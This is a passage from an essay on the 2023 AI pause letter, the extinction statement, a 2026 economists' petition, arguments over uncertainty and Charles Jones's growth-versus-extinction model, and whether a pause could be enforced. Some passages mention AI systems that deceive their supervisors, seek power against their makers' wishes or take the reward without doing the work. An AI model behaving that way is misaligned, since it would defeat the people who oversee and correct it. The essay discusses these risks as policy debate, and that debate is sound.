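People can trust a model because it writes well, even if it makes too many mistakes to deserve that trust, and as models get larger, their persuasiveness may grow faster than their accuracy. But someone who fears this should mainly want companies to be slower to sell their models, so a pause in training alone did not fit these signers' complaint very well.

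A friend of Aaronson's, an academic who doubted that AI would end the world, signed for a more practical reason. The friend had watched colleagues write papers on the safety of ChatGPT, only for GPT-4 to make the work obsolete a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was long enough to get a paper into a conference. The friend's concern was reasonable, because outside researchers can't learn much about a model's faults if its maker replaces it before they finish studying it.

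Aaronson had more respect for Yudkowsky, whose position he considered consistent. Yudkowsky's followers could answer all four questions: AI might become to people what people are to orangutans, six months was far too short but better than nothing, training could resume once mathematics explained why the systems would do no harm, and GPT-4 was terrifying because it was so impressive. But Aaronson saw too many gaps in the story that led from a GPT-5 training run to the death of everyone on Earth, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world. He added that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might change his mind about a pause.

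No such tragedy had occurred by 31 May, when his name was already on the extinction statement, but he could sign it without changing his mind. In March he had called the case for extreme caution "far from absurd", and he had not ruled out that advanced AI would one day need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. He had objected to a pause of a certain length with no clear end. The extinction statement doesn't call for a pause, so three of his four questions don't apply to it. As for the fourth, a story with gaps can still be likely enough to deserve attention.

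### What a signature proves

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, signed the extinction statement even though he did not believe AI might cause extinction.

On 1 June, after newspapers had reported that experts were warning of extinction, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed such a risk. He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, all dangers to take seriously without panicking, and he thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and decided that he should learn not to sign group statements, though his name is still on the list.

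A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction* thought that only a text with very little content could attract such a range of signatories. But even its twenty-two words contained two ideas, and Schneier signed in support of only one of them. Nobody knows how many others did the same. Yudkowsky, who also signed, certainly meant "extinction" literally.

There is better evidence about the pause letter. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a university course. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early ones from MIT, and got 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, from five continents, and collected other answers through online forms. The group included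 retired academics, active researchers, law professors and heads of companies.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signer expected one. A large majority also did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

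The signatories agreed that AI was developing too fast, and they wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to reach the developers. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and he suspected that they had slowed down a little. Others hoped to reach governments or the public. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would.

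Many of these people were as keen on technology as any progress writer. Phillip Isola of MIT was excited about drug discovery, and the philosopher Steve Petersen hoped for fusion energy and cures for cancer. But none of them would have left AI entirely to the free market. Winfield argued that regulation had made aviation both safe and innovative, and Collier later made much the same point about aviation to Crawford. James Koppel was among the strictest. He thought that nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build them.

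Struckman and Kupiec admitted that their sample was tiny and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they wrote to took part, MIT was overrepresented, and signers with mixed feelings may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The results show that the letter's early expert support was much looser than the list suggested, but not what most signers thought. The Future of Life Institute had conceded as much in its FAQs, writing that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that this was fine.

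At least six participants later signed the extinction statement: Isola, Petersen, Vardi, Andrew Barto, Benjamin Rosman and Alessandro Saffiotti. Vardi, the oddest case, rejected nearly everything in the pause letter but signed both documents. He had also raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, so his criticism of the letter does not seem to have come from wanting less regulation than it proposed.

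### "We Must Act Now"

The petition that Cowen signed in July 2026, and that Noah Smith refused to sign, had four organisers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists them as Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR. Brynjolfsson and Korinek had been among the first to sign the extinction statement in 2023. By July 2026 Korinek was on leave from his university and working at Anthropic.

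The new statement is a few sentences long. The signers agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject at once and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people. The statement contains no mention of extinction and no request for a pause.

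The economists' warning came out on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, from Paul Krugman on the left to the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, as had Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

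The organisers stressed different things. Brynjolfsson said that AI was advancing far faster than anyone's understanding of its economic effects. Korinek argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but might have only a few years with AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Agrawal thought that political and economic institutions would decide whether AI raised living standards or concentrated wealth. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog and mostly wanted a coordinated effort to understand it better.

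That may be how Cowen came to sign, although the new statement is as vague as the pause letter he had criticised about how governments would build the institutions it calls for. He may have supported the research and not minded the rest, or he may have come to think that AI needed some new institutions after all.

Other free-market economists now made the complaint he had made three years earlier. In *This is something*, Henderson agreed with the statement's first two points but found the word "steer" troubling, because it sounded to him like government control and the signers did not explain how policymakers would steer. He was disappointed that Cowen had signed, and more disappointed that Tabarrok, whom he considered the stronger believer in free markets, had too.

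John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution was blunter. He wrote that he was glad no policymaker had steered the development of the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had "destroyed it". The progress community often uses the nuclear example, and it is a fair one. The steam example is weaker, because governments regulated boilers after many had exploded and the industry still flourished. But those rules addressed a known fault in an existing machine, while Cochrane was objecting to people who wanted to choose a technology's direction before they understood it.

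Smith's objections to steering AI were much like Cochrane's, but in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) also objected to signing itself. He expected the organisers to publish detailed proposals eventually, when few people would remember who had signed only the first text, so his name would lend support to policies he had never seen. He wanted to avoid the kind of misunderstanding that Schneier had complained about after signing. Brad DeLong, an economist who reposted the article, called it "a very fair point".

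Smith also thought he could guess what the proposals would be. Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate he associated with the idea of steering AI, had said that he could not sign the first draft and had helped to revise it. Smith suspected that the passage about steering was included to get Acemoglu to sign. He predicted that any panel of experts who tried to steer AI would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. He made an exception for security, where he agreed that AI was a very severe threat and that governments had to act. He said he would consider signing if the organisers added specific policies.

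Some people found the statement too weak. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed it, but told *AI Tech Brief* that it established no principle for the government to follow. Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, considered it about as bland as a document could be, and compared it with the *New York Times* headline, in which economists and technology leaders warned of "A.I. Threats". Newspapers had similarly turned Schneier's comparison into a prediction of extinction.

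Acemoglu signed because he wanted companies to turn away from artificial general intelligence, which he called an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. Cowen signed the same text, although he still opposed heavy regulation.

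## Does deep uncertainty count for or against caution?

Almost everyone in this debate admitted that they did not know how advanced AI would turn out, but they drew very different conclusions. Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI anywhere from 10% to 90%, and thought an ideal world would pause at once. Nielsen could not decide what to do. Cowen wanted to go ahead, in large part because the future was unknown.

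### Radical agnosticism

Cowen did not number the steps of his March 2023 argument, but they are easy to separate:

1. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radically new technology, or even the medium-run effects.
2. Advanced AI is a radically new technology.
3. Every specific story about where AI will lead is therefore unlikely, including any story that ends in human extinction.
4. One unlikely story among many is a poor reason to stop.

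He also had a theory about why clever people frightened themselves anyway. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a tale of destruction is short and easy to follow, whereas nobody can describe how a whole society would adapt to AI. People who start from a blank slate and keep arguing will therefore get gloomier the longer they go on. At some point, he wrote, their "inner Hayekian" has to pull them away. (The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among so many people that no planner could collect it.)

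This may well be a real bias, and it is a reason to treat the estimates of people who have spent years on such arguments as too high, but it doesn't show how much too high. Destruction is easy in reality as well as in stories, and if there are many more ways to wreck a civilisation than to keep one going, some of the pessimism is justified.

In the same essay, Cowen made his own long-run forecast that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. He could defend it by saying that new technologies have usually worked out well, which is a judgement about a broad class of outcomes rather than a specific scenario. But his opponents can make that kind of judgement too.

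### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Noah Smith, Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander quickly replied to Cowen, and Cowen replied to Alexander. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) listed these replies on 30 March.

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reduced the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" stands for Marginal Revolution) to the claim that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore it will be fine. He then looked for a better version and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers have just spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth.

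Cowen might have meant that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so people should assume that AI won't unless they have strong evidence that it will. But nobody has a record of earlier starships to consult, or of earlier machines more intelligent than people. An optimist can cite a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed everyone, while a pessimist can cite about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species evolved from an earlier human-like one and, according to Alexander, wiped it out. Alexander overstated the evolutionary evidence, since nobody knows why most of those species disappeared. Still, Cowen had given no reason to prefer the list of inventions.

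Or Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, which would give it a probability of about 1%. Alexander replied that, by this reasoning, people could make the starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium, religious converts or a home on Venus.

The remaining candidate was a rule that the chance of anything unproven is zero. Alexander compared this to the reasoning of doctors who, early in the Covid pandemic, found no study showing that the virus could spread between people and told everyone to relax.

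His objection about counting outcomes is the strongest, because it shows that the unpredictability of AI doesn't imply that extinction is unlikely. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves, and any particular sequence of moves is extremely improbable, but nobody doubts who will win. Extinction is like the result of the game, in that it could come about in a great many ways. Each of them can be very unlikely without their combined probability being small.

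Alexander went too far in the other direction. He wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and used the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" as his example. That works for a single meaningless question but not for AI, where the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. "Extinction or not" gives extinction a 50% chance, while "extinction, subjugation, coexistence or no great change" gives it 25%. Alexander had criticized Cowen for much the same fault. His own estimate of 33% came from thinking about the specific question for a long time, and he wanted Cowen to do the same and name a number.

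The chess example starts from the assumption that people will lose, and Mowshowitz tried to give a reason to expect that. He thought that if somebody gave a goal to an intelligence that was faster and more capable than humans and could copy itself, it would by default end up controlling the future. He also thought that most of the futures it might create would be worthless by human standards, because the world suits people only as long as people shape it. His uncertainty about the details therefore made him more worried.

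He also doubted that long-run prediction is as hopeless as Cowen claimed. Someone who saw the first fires could not have foreseen the steam engine, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate the other animals. He pointed out that the Greeks told roughly that story about Prometheus, whose gift of fire let humans displace the gods. The example is weak because the Greeks told the story long after people had learned to use fire. But the general point is reasonable, since people can often foresee who will gain power from a change even if they can't foresee how that power will be used.

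Mowshowitz's position depends on the claims that companies will build systems much more capable than people, that those systems will pursue goals, and that nobody will know how to control them. Hanson rejected the last claim because he expected customers, courts and competitors to keep AI under control. They disagree about how AI will work, and pointing out that the future is uncertain doesn't settle that disagreement.

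### Cowen's reply

Cowen answered Alexander in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling his post a "gross misrepresentation". He said it left out that AI was arriving anyway, that China was a rival, and that people can reason from history as well as from probabilities. He also said Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, which is too deep for anyone to assign meaningful probabilities. Cowen complained that the pause letter's signatories came from too few fields, and asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were.

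He was right that Alexander had ignored his claim that nobody could stop AI. But if that claim is true, his agnosticism about the risk matters little, because people will have to live with AI whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%. If the claim is false, agnosticism alone is a poor reason to go ahead with AI.

Cowen wrote that people can't do much more about safety until they have seen more of the progress. If he is right, a society that pauses because it is uncertain may stay uncertain. That makes uncertainty a reason against a pause, but the same argument supports building more capable systems gradually and studying each one, which is roughly what many cautious people want.

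### The demand for a model

In April Cowen changed his approach and asked the worriers for better evidence. In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he described asking GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI was high. The answer listed a report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, with the caveat that neither was quite what he wanted. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed. He had also asked people who ought to know, and one answered "zero".

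He reasoned that if the chance of catastrophe were 30% or more, somebody ought to be able to model the basic mechanics. He asked young researchers what they would conclude about any other field with so few published models. He conceded that none of this showed the claims were wrong.

Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in the comments, and Cowen reposted his reply on Marginal Revolution as *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023). Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he did not expect a formal model to add much. He wanted people to see it as a credible scientific hypothesis that AI systems might seek power against their makers' wishes. He argued that anyone who found it credible would want to investigate it, whether they put the chance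 at 10% or 90%.

Cowen was more specific about what he wanted when he discussed a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans and put the probability of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen asked for a model with two extra assumptions. The first was that people would keep and copy the AIs that pleased them, so AIs would evolve to please people, at least for a while. The second was that people could use contracts that reward an AI for doing what they want, as employers do with staff. Economists have studied such contracts for decades and know that, in theory, an employer can get the best possible result from an agent who doesn't mind risk. Cowen ended by asking whether he could talk Hendrycks down to 79%.

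These questions are much more useful than the claim that all futures are distant, because they give a reason to expect a tolerable future. But they have fairly obvious limits. If people keep the AIs that please them, they will also keep AIs that are merely good at seeming pleasing. A contract works only if the agent can't take the reward without doing the work, and that gets harder to guarantee as the agent becomes more capable than its employer. Cowen allowed for some of this by adding "at least in the early days".

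Cowen repeated the challenge on EconTalk in May. *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk* quotes him as saying that in twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done". That was too strong, because Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had already built quantitative models of when transformative AI might arrive and how fast it might then improve. But those models are about the speed of progress, and Cowen wanted one that ended in catastrophe.

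People tried to give Cowen a model. One respondent wrote a small simulation in which AIs became better aligned at first, then much worse once they could deceive people better than people could supervise them. The respondent sent it to Cowen and reported that they both considered it interesting but not real evidence. Joseph Carlsmith had written a long report that breaks the path to disaster into steps and gives each a probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned that report into a working model whose numbers readers can change. Carlsmith's report was among the papers that Cowen had already looked at and judged "not close to counting".

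A model of this kind can also produce a low estimate of risk. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates allowed for uncertainty of a factor of ten or more in the probability of each step. Multiplying several such probabilities gives a low product if even one of them is very low, so most combinations come out small. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

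This is the best argument that deep uncertainty should make people less worried, and it is much better than counting scenarios. But it works only if disaster requires every step in a chain, which Mowshowitz denied. Someone deciding whether to take a gamble should also care about the average risk across all the possibilities, and a few very dangerous ones can pull that average well above the typical figure.

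The lack of a canonical model proves less than Cowen suggested. One commenter asked how anyone ten million years ago could have modelled the danger that apes' descendants would pose to the descendants of ground sloths, which lived on another continent and could have crushed an ape in a fight. The useful part of the answer would have been a speculative story about apes inventing weapons. Also, someone who gives several possible dangers a 10% chance each should expect most to look harmless after proper study, so those still on the list will tend to be the ones that are hard to study.

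Better models might not have ended the argument either. When Patel asked about a model in which a much larger population produces explosive growth, Cowen rejected it as "far too much a one-factor model". Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics later treated extinction and growth formally in "The Economics of p(doom)". In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis took the paper mainly as a reminder that some worriers would like to end AI development altogether.

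### Knightian uncertainty and the next few decades

Cowen mentioned Knightian uncertainty only in passing, but Crawford, in his exchange with Collier, used it to explain why progress people refuse to give a probability of doom.

Collier agreed with part of this. She thought the number lumped together very different outcomes, since one person might mean extinction and another might mean people confined to Earth as a lush nature reserve. She also thought it could give a false sense of rigour, and that effective altruists were probably getting it wrong. But she did not accept that the question was unknowable. Most of the arguments, she wrote, start from observations about today's systems and ask how those systems might perform over the next few years or decades. Calling that Knightian means saying that nobody can tell whether the world is heading for a singularity or for several more centuries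 of business as usual.

Someone could instead say that the case against doom is overwhelming, which Collier found more plausible. But that is a claim about the evidence, and its supporters would have to argue for it.

Collier had mentioned an old essay in which Bostrom suggested that people might need to build AGI sooner, as protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford replied briefly that this was a great example of how hard it is to predict the future, especially the details that often decide the outcome. It is a good example, and an uncomfortable one for people who trust Bostrom's judgement about AI.

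Crawford's own record supports Collier. Crawford predicted that people would deploy AI systems with goals, and software agents were in common use within three years. Smith had not expected this and had to change his mind. People who followed the trends made better predictions than people who assumed that AI systems would stay roughly as they were in 2023.

But forecasters can't work out how likely AI is to kill everyone by extending trends in what it can do. They can project test scores a few years ahead, but they have no comparable trend for whether a system much more capable than people would stay under human control, because nobody has built one. According to *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, forecasts that need several assumptions to hold become unknowable beyond about ten years. Crawford's refusal to give a probability is more reasonable for the question of control than for the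 advances in capability that would come before it.

Refusing to give a probability still leaves people with a decision to make. Economists who have formalised Knightian uncertainty often assume that people judge each option by the worst odds they can't rule out. Someone who applied that rule to AI would usually be more cautious than someone who averaged the possibilities. Cowen could reply that the rule should also apply to a pause, since slowing down has bad outcomes too. That is fair, so anyone using the rule has to compare the dangers on both sides.

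### Jones's model

Charles Jones, who studies long-run growth at Stanford, quantified that comparison. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, he began with rough calculations out of curiosity, and the results surprised him. He presented his model on 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement, in a lecture that Markus' Academy (2023) summarised.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his model, the AI runs for T years, bringing growth of g and a chance of extinction of δ (delta) each year. The chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT). Survivors keep the higher consumption permanently, and extinction has a value of zero.

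Jones also needed a measure of how much better life gets as people grow richer, which economists call utility. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, however rich people already are. The society should then choose T to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

Here v is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6.

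One more year of AI adds g to the expression in brackets, but it also brings a chance δ of losing everything there. The society should stop when the two are equal, or g = δ(v + gT), which gives:

T = 1/δ − v/g

Jones assumed that AI would bring 10% annual growth, about five times the usual American rate, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The best choice is then to use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today, and the society accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction (1 − e^(−0.4)).

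This is the paper's most striking result, but it's easy to read too much into it, because the gamble raises the expected value only from 6 to about 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would give about 6.5, more than three-quarters of the gain, with an 18% risk of extinction instead of 33%. Someone even slightly more averse to extinction would stop much earlier.

The answer also changes abruptly with δ. At a yearly risk of 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10 years, so the society should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is g/v, or about 1.7%. At 0.5%, the society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction in return for consumption more than a million times higher. Jones described his values for δ as "completely made up".

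### One per cent or two?

Jones solved the cases of a 1% and a 2% annual risk separately, and noted that both are well within the range of what people might believe. His formula can also be used without knowing which is right. If each is equally likely and the society must choose in advance how many years to use AI, the best choice is about seven and a half years, with a total risk of around 11%. A society that judges each option by the worst odds would assume 2% and not start at all. Either way, uncertainty leads to far less use of AI than the 40 years that would be best if the risk were certainly 1%.

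In the same calculation, running the AI for seven and a half years without knowing the risk raises the expected value by only about 0.04. If the society could learn the true risk before it started, and then run the AI for either 40 years or not at all, the gain would be about 0.35. This difference is a strong argument for research before deployment. The argument is weaker if Cowen was right that people learn about safety mainly by building more capable systems, because they would then have to take some of the risk that the research was meant to avoid.

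### When riches stop helping

The 40-year answer depends on logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit. Many economists think the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how fast it falls, with 1 for logarithmic utility and higher values for a faster fall. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit.

With γ = 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years instead of 40. Consumption then rises by 57% instead of 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 4% instead of 33%. With γ = 3, the society stops after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the society never starts with either value of γ.

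A simple calculation explains the collapse. If life today has a value of 6 and γ is 2, its value can't rise above 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better, and few people would risk much for that.

Jones then built a fuller model, in which the economy grows at 2% a year without AI and adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. He used it to calculate the highest risk worth taking. In one version, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In another, a "singularity" makes consumption infinite immediately.

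| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, the society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones found this "unappealing", which is a good reason to trust the lower rows more. In those rows, infinitely productive AI hardly changes how much risk the society should accept, but longer lives change it a great deal. The value of extra wealth soon levels off, whereas longer lives can be weighed directly against extinction risk because both affect people's chance of dying.

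The best case for accepting danger from AI is therefore medical. Cowen's cheap and plentiful intelligence would justify quite a lot of risk if it cured cancer and heart disease, but very little if it only made people richer. The lower rows also show that even a fairly optimistic estimate of the risk can leave the decision close. Bates's 1.6% is just below the 1.9% limit for γ = 3 and fast growth.

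Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and no medical gains, Jones found that it lowered the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because there was more future to lose. With the death rate halved, it raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster for ever. But even with a fixed number of births each year, Jones calculated that a utilitarian who counted all future lives equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double the length of life. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt this way of adding up lives.

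### What the model leaves out

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) took the risk from AI as given, rather than trying to show that AI is dangerous, and examined what to do once someone has a probability of catastrophe in mind. For an account of how the risk might arise, he cited a paper by Ngo and two colleagues, one of those Cowen had said did not count. A version of Jones's paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, but it does not meet Cowen's demand for a refereed model that ends in a high probability of catastrophe.

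He also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds. He acknowledged that many people think extinction is worse, and they would want lower limits than his.

The model has a single decision-maker, with no rival companies or countries, an assumption that *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma model* shares and calls "a big if!" The model also leaves out differences in wealth, although Jones pointed out that the poor have more to gain from growth and might reasonably accept gambles that the rich would refuse. Most of the people who signed or answered the pause letter were rich by world standards.

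Cowen would object most to the assumption in Jones's model that a society that rejects AI faces no risk of extinction. He thought AI could help against other existential risks. Suppose that the world without AI had a 10% chance of extinction from some other cause, and that AI would remove it. The limit for γ = 2 and fast growth would then rise from 4.9% to about 14%. But to use this result, Cowen would need to estimate both the risk from AI and the risk without it, and he had said that nobody could.

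Jones also left out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the danger is lower. In a 2025 paper, he examined how much to spend on reducing the risk, a question that had at first seemed to him too open-ended for standard economics. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added a decision about how long to pause. After an error in its code was corrected in August 2025, some pause was the best choice under certain assumptions.

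His figures also give a rough estimate of the losses from the six-month pause that the letter asked for. Delaying a jump from 2% to 10% growth by half a year would leave consumption at most 4% lower. Since a year of life is worth at least six years of consumption in the model, that loss is equivalent to an extinction risk of no more than about 0.7%. If AI would also have halved the death rate, the extra deaths during the delay would add another quarter of a percentage point to that risk. Even with very generous assumptions about the benefits of AI, then, a six-month pause would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

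## Could a pause have worked?

A six-month pause could reduce the danger only if the leading labs agreed to stop, someone checked that they did, and the world was better prepared when they started again. Opponents of the pause letter doubted that any of this would happen, and they were right that the labs would not stop.

### Why no lab paused

When the six months ended in September 2023, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but they were in a "race to the bottom" and "no company can pause alone".

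The labs face a standard collective-action problem. Even if every lab would prefer that they all stop rather than all continue, each one gains by training while its rivals wait. Executives risk nothing by saying in private that they want a pause, so Tegmark's account is weak evidence of what they would have accepted. But in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies publicly described the same competitive pressure.

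Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that the few labs able to train anything beyond GPT-4 could agree to stop, without a new agency or a vote in Congress. He may have underestimated competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Even a voluntary pause might therefore have needed official permission, which would have given Cowen's doubts about politicians more force.

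In an April Bloomberg column, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) predicted that merely announcing a voluntary pause would attract regulators and Congress, and perhaps investigations. Politicians would then polarise the issue, and the delay might go on indefinitely, because nobody had said what proof would allow training to resume. He also feared that talented people would leave some of America's most innovative companies. Nobody can test these predictions, since there was no pause. But refusing to pause did not keep politicians away for long, since the US government was restricting individual AI models by the summer of 2026.

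The requested pause might also have restricted OpenAI less than it seemed to. Altman said at an event in mid-April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. A lab with no large training run planned for the next few months can easily promise not to start one, but the promise changes very little.

### Hardware overhang

During a pause on large training runs, chipmakers could still produce better chips and researchers could still find more efficient methods. If companies used all these improvements at once when the pause ended, they might skip the intermediate models whose faults people could have studied. This hardware overhang could make a pause more dangerous than gradual progress.

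Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), noted that the price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If hardware kept improving at that rate during a pause, a training run would be roughly 11% to 16% cheaper after six months and 10 to 32 times cheaper after ten years. Methods can improve faster. Barnett cited an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. If language models improved at the same pace, better hardware and methods together would cut the cost of training a model of a given quality by a little under half in six months.

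That is much smaller than the usual gap between one generation of frontier models and the next, so Mowshowitz was probably right that six months was too short for overhang to matter much. The objection is far stronger against a ten-year pause. Supporters of a long pause can reply that it should also limit chip production, as Karnofsky's ideal version did, and that research into better methods would slow if nobody could test them on large models. But limits on chips would require much more enforcement.

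Barnett also argued that overhang could prolong a pause. If officials expected capabilities to jump suddenly when training resumed, they would have a good reason to keep the restrictions, and the expected jump would grow while they waited.

### China and the cost of enforcement

A country that is ahead can slow down by as much as its lead without falling behind. Much of the argument about China therefore depends on how much time safety work needs. In 2026, Amodei thought that one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wrote that America's lead was much shorter than that, and concluded that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

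Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thought America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. His proposal answers Cowen's objection about rivals better than the pause letter did, because it covers what to do if the rival refuses. But it depends on American officials judging correctly how far behind China is.

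Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of advanced chips. These aims partly conflict because export controls do little to build trust, but the controls also give the United States something to bargain with. By November 2026 the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps fall far short of an arms-control treaty, but they go further than Cowen's remarks about the World Trade Organization and the war in Ukraine suggested was likely.

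Barnett made the most detailed case that a long pause would be hard to enforce. He compared enforcing one to eliminating tax havens, which survive because each one profits from undercutting the rest. A country that broke an agreement on AI might gain far more than any tax haven does. Enforcement would also get harder every year as training got cheaper. He calculated that even if an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel out the increase within about a decade. Improvements in method often come from small experiments and published papers, so stopping them would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state.

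This objection is persuasive against a thirty-year pause but has little bearing on a six-month one. In 2023 very few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, and they needed large, conspicuous data centres. Inspectors could have monitored a handful of sites without tracking everyone who owned a computer.

Larsen and Dean proposed one form such inspection might take in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). AI companies would regularly report how they used their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. A limit on capability research would move much of that 64% to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by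 a year.

Crawford objected to licences for chips and training runs because he feared worldwide surveillance. Auditing a few companies' accounts is much less intrusive, but the cap would bind only companies whose governments took part. It would also leave a considerable overhang, since a company could move its chips from customers back to research on the day the cap ended.

### Do temporary restrictions end?

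Barnett listed several restrictions on technology that ended quickly and several that lasted. His examples can be used to test the saying Cowen quoted on Marginal Revolution, that nothing in politics is so permanent as the temporary. The cases below include four of Barnett's and two restrictions on AI products.

| Restriction | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Nearly three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground |
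| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | About seven months | Scientists agreed on safety rules and resumed |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | US funding for some experiments on viruses | About three years | Funding resumed, with extra review |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The country's oldest reactors | Three months planned | Germany closed all its reactors by April 2023 |
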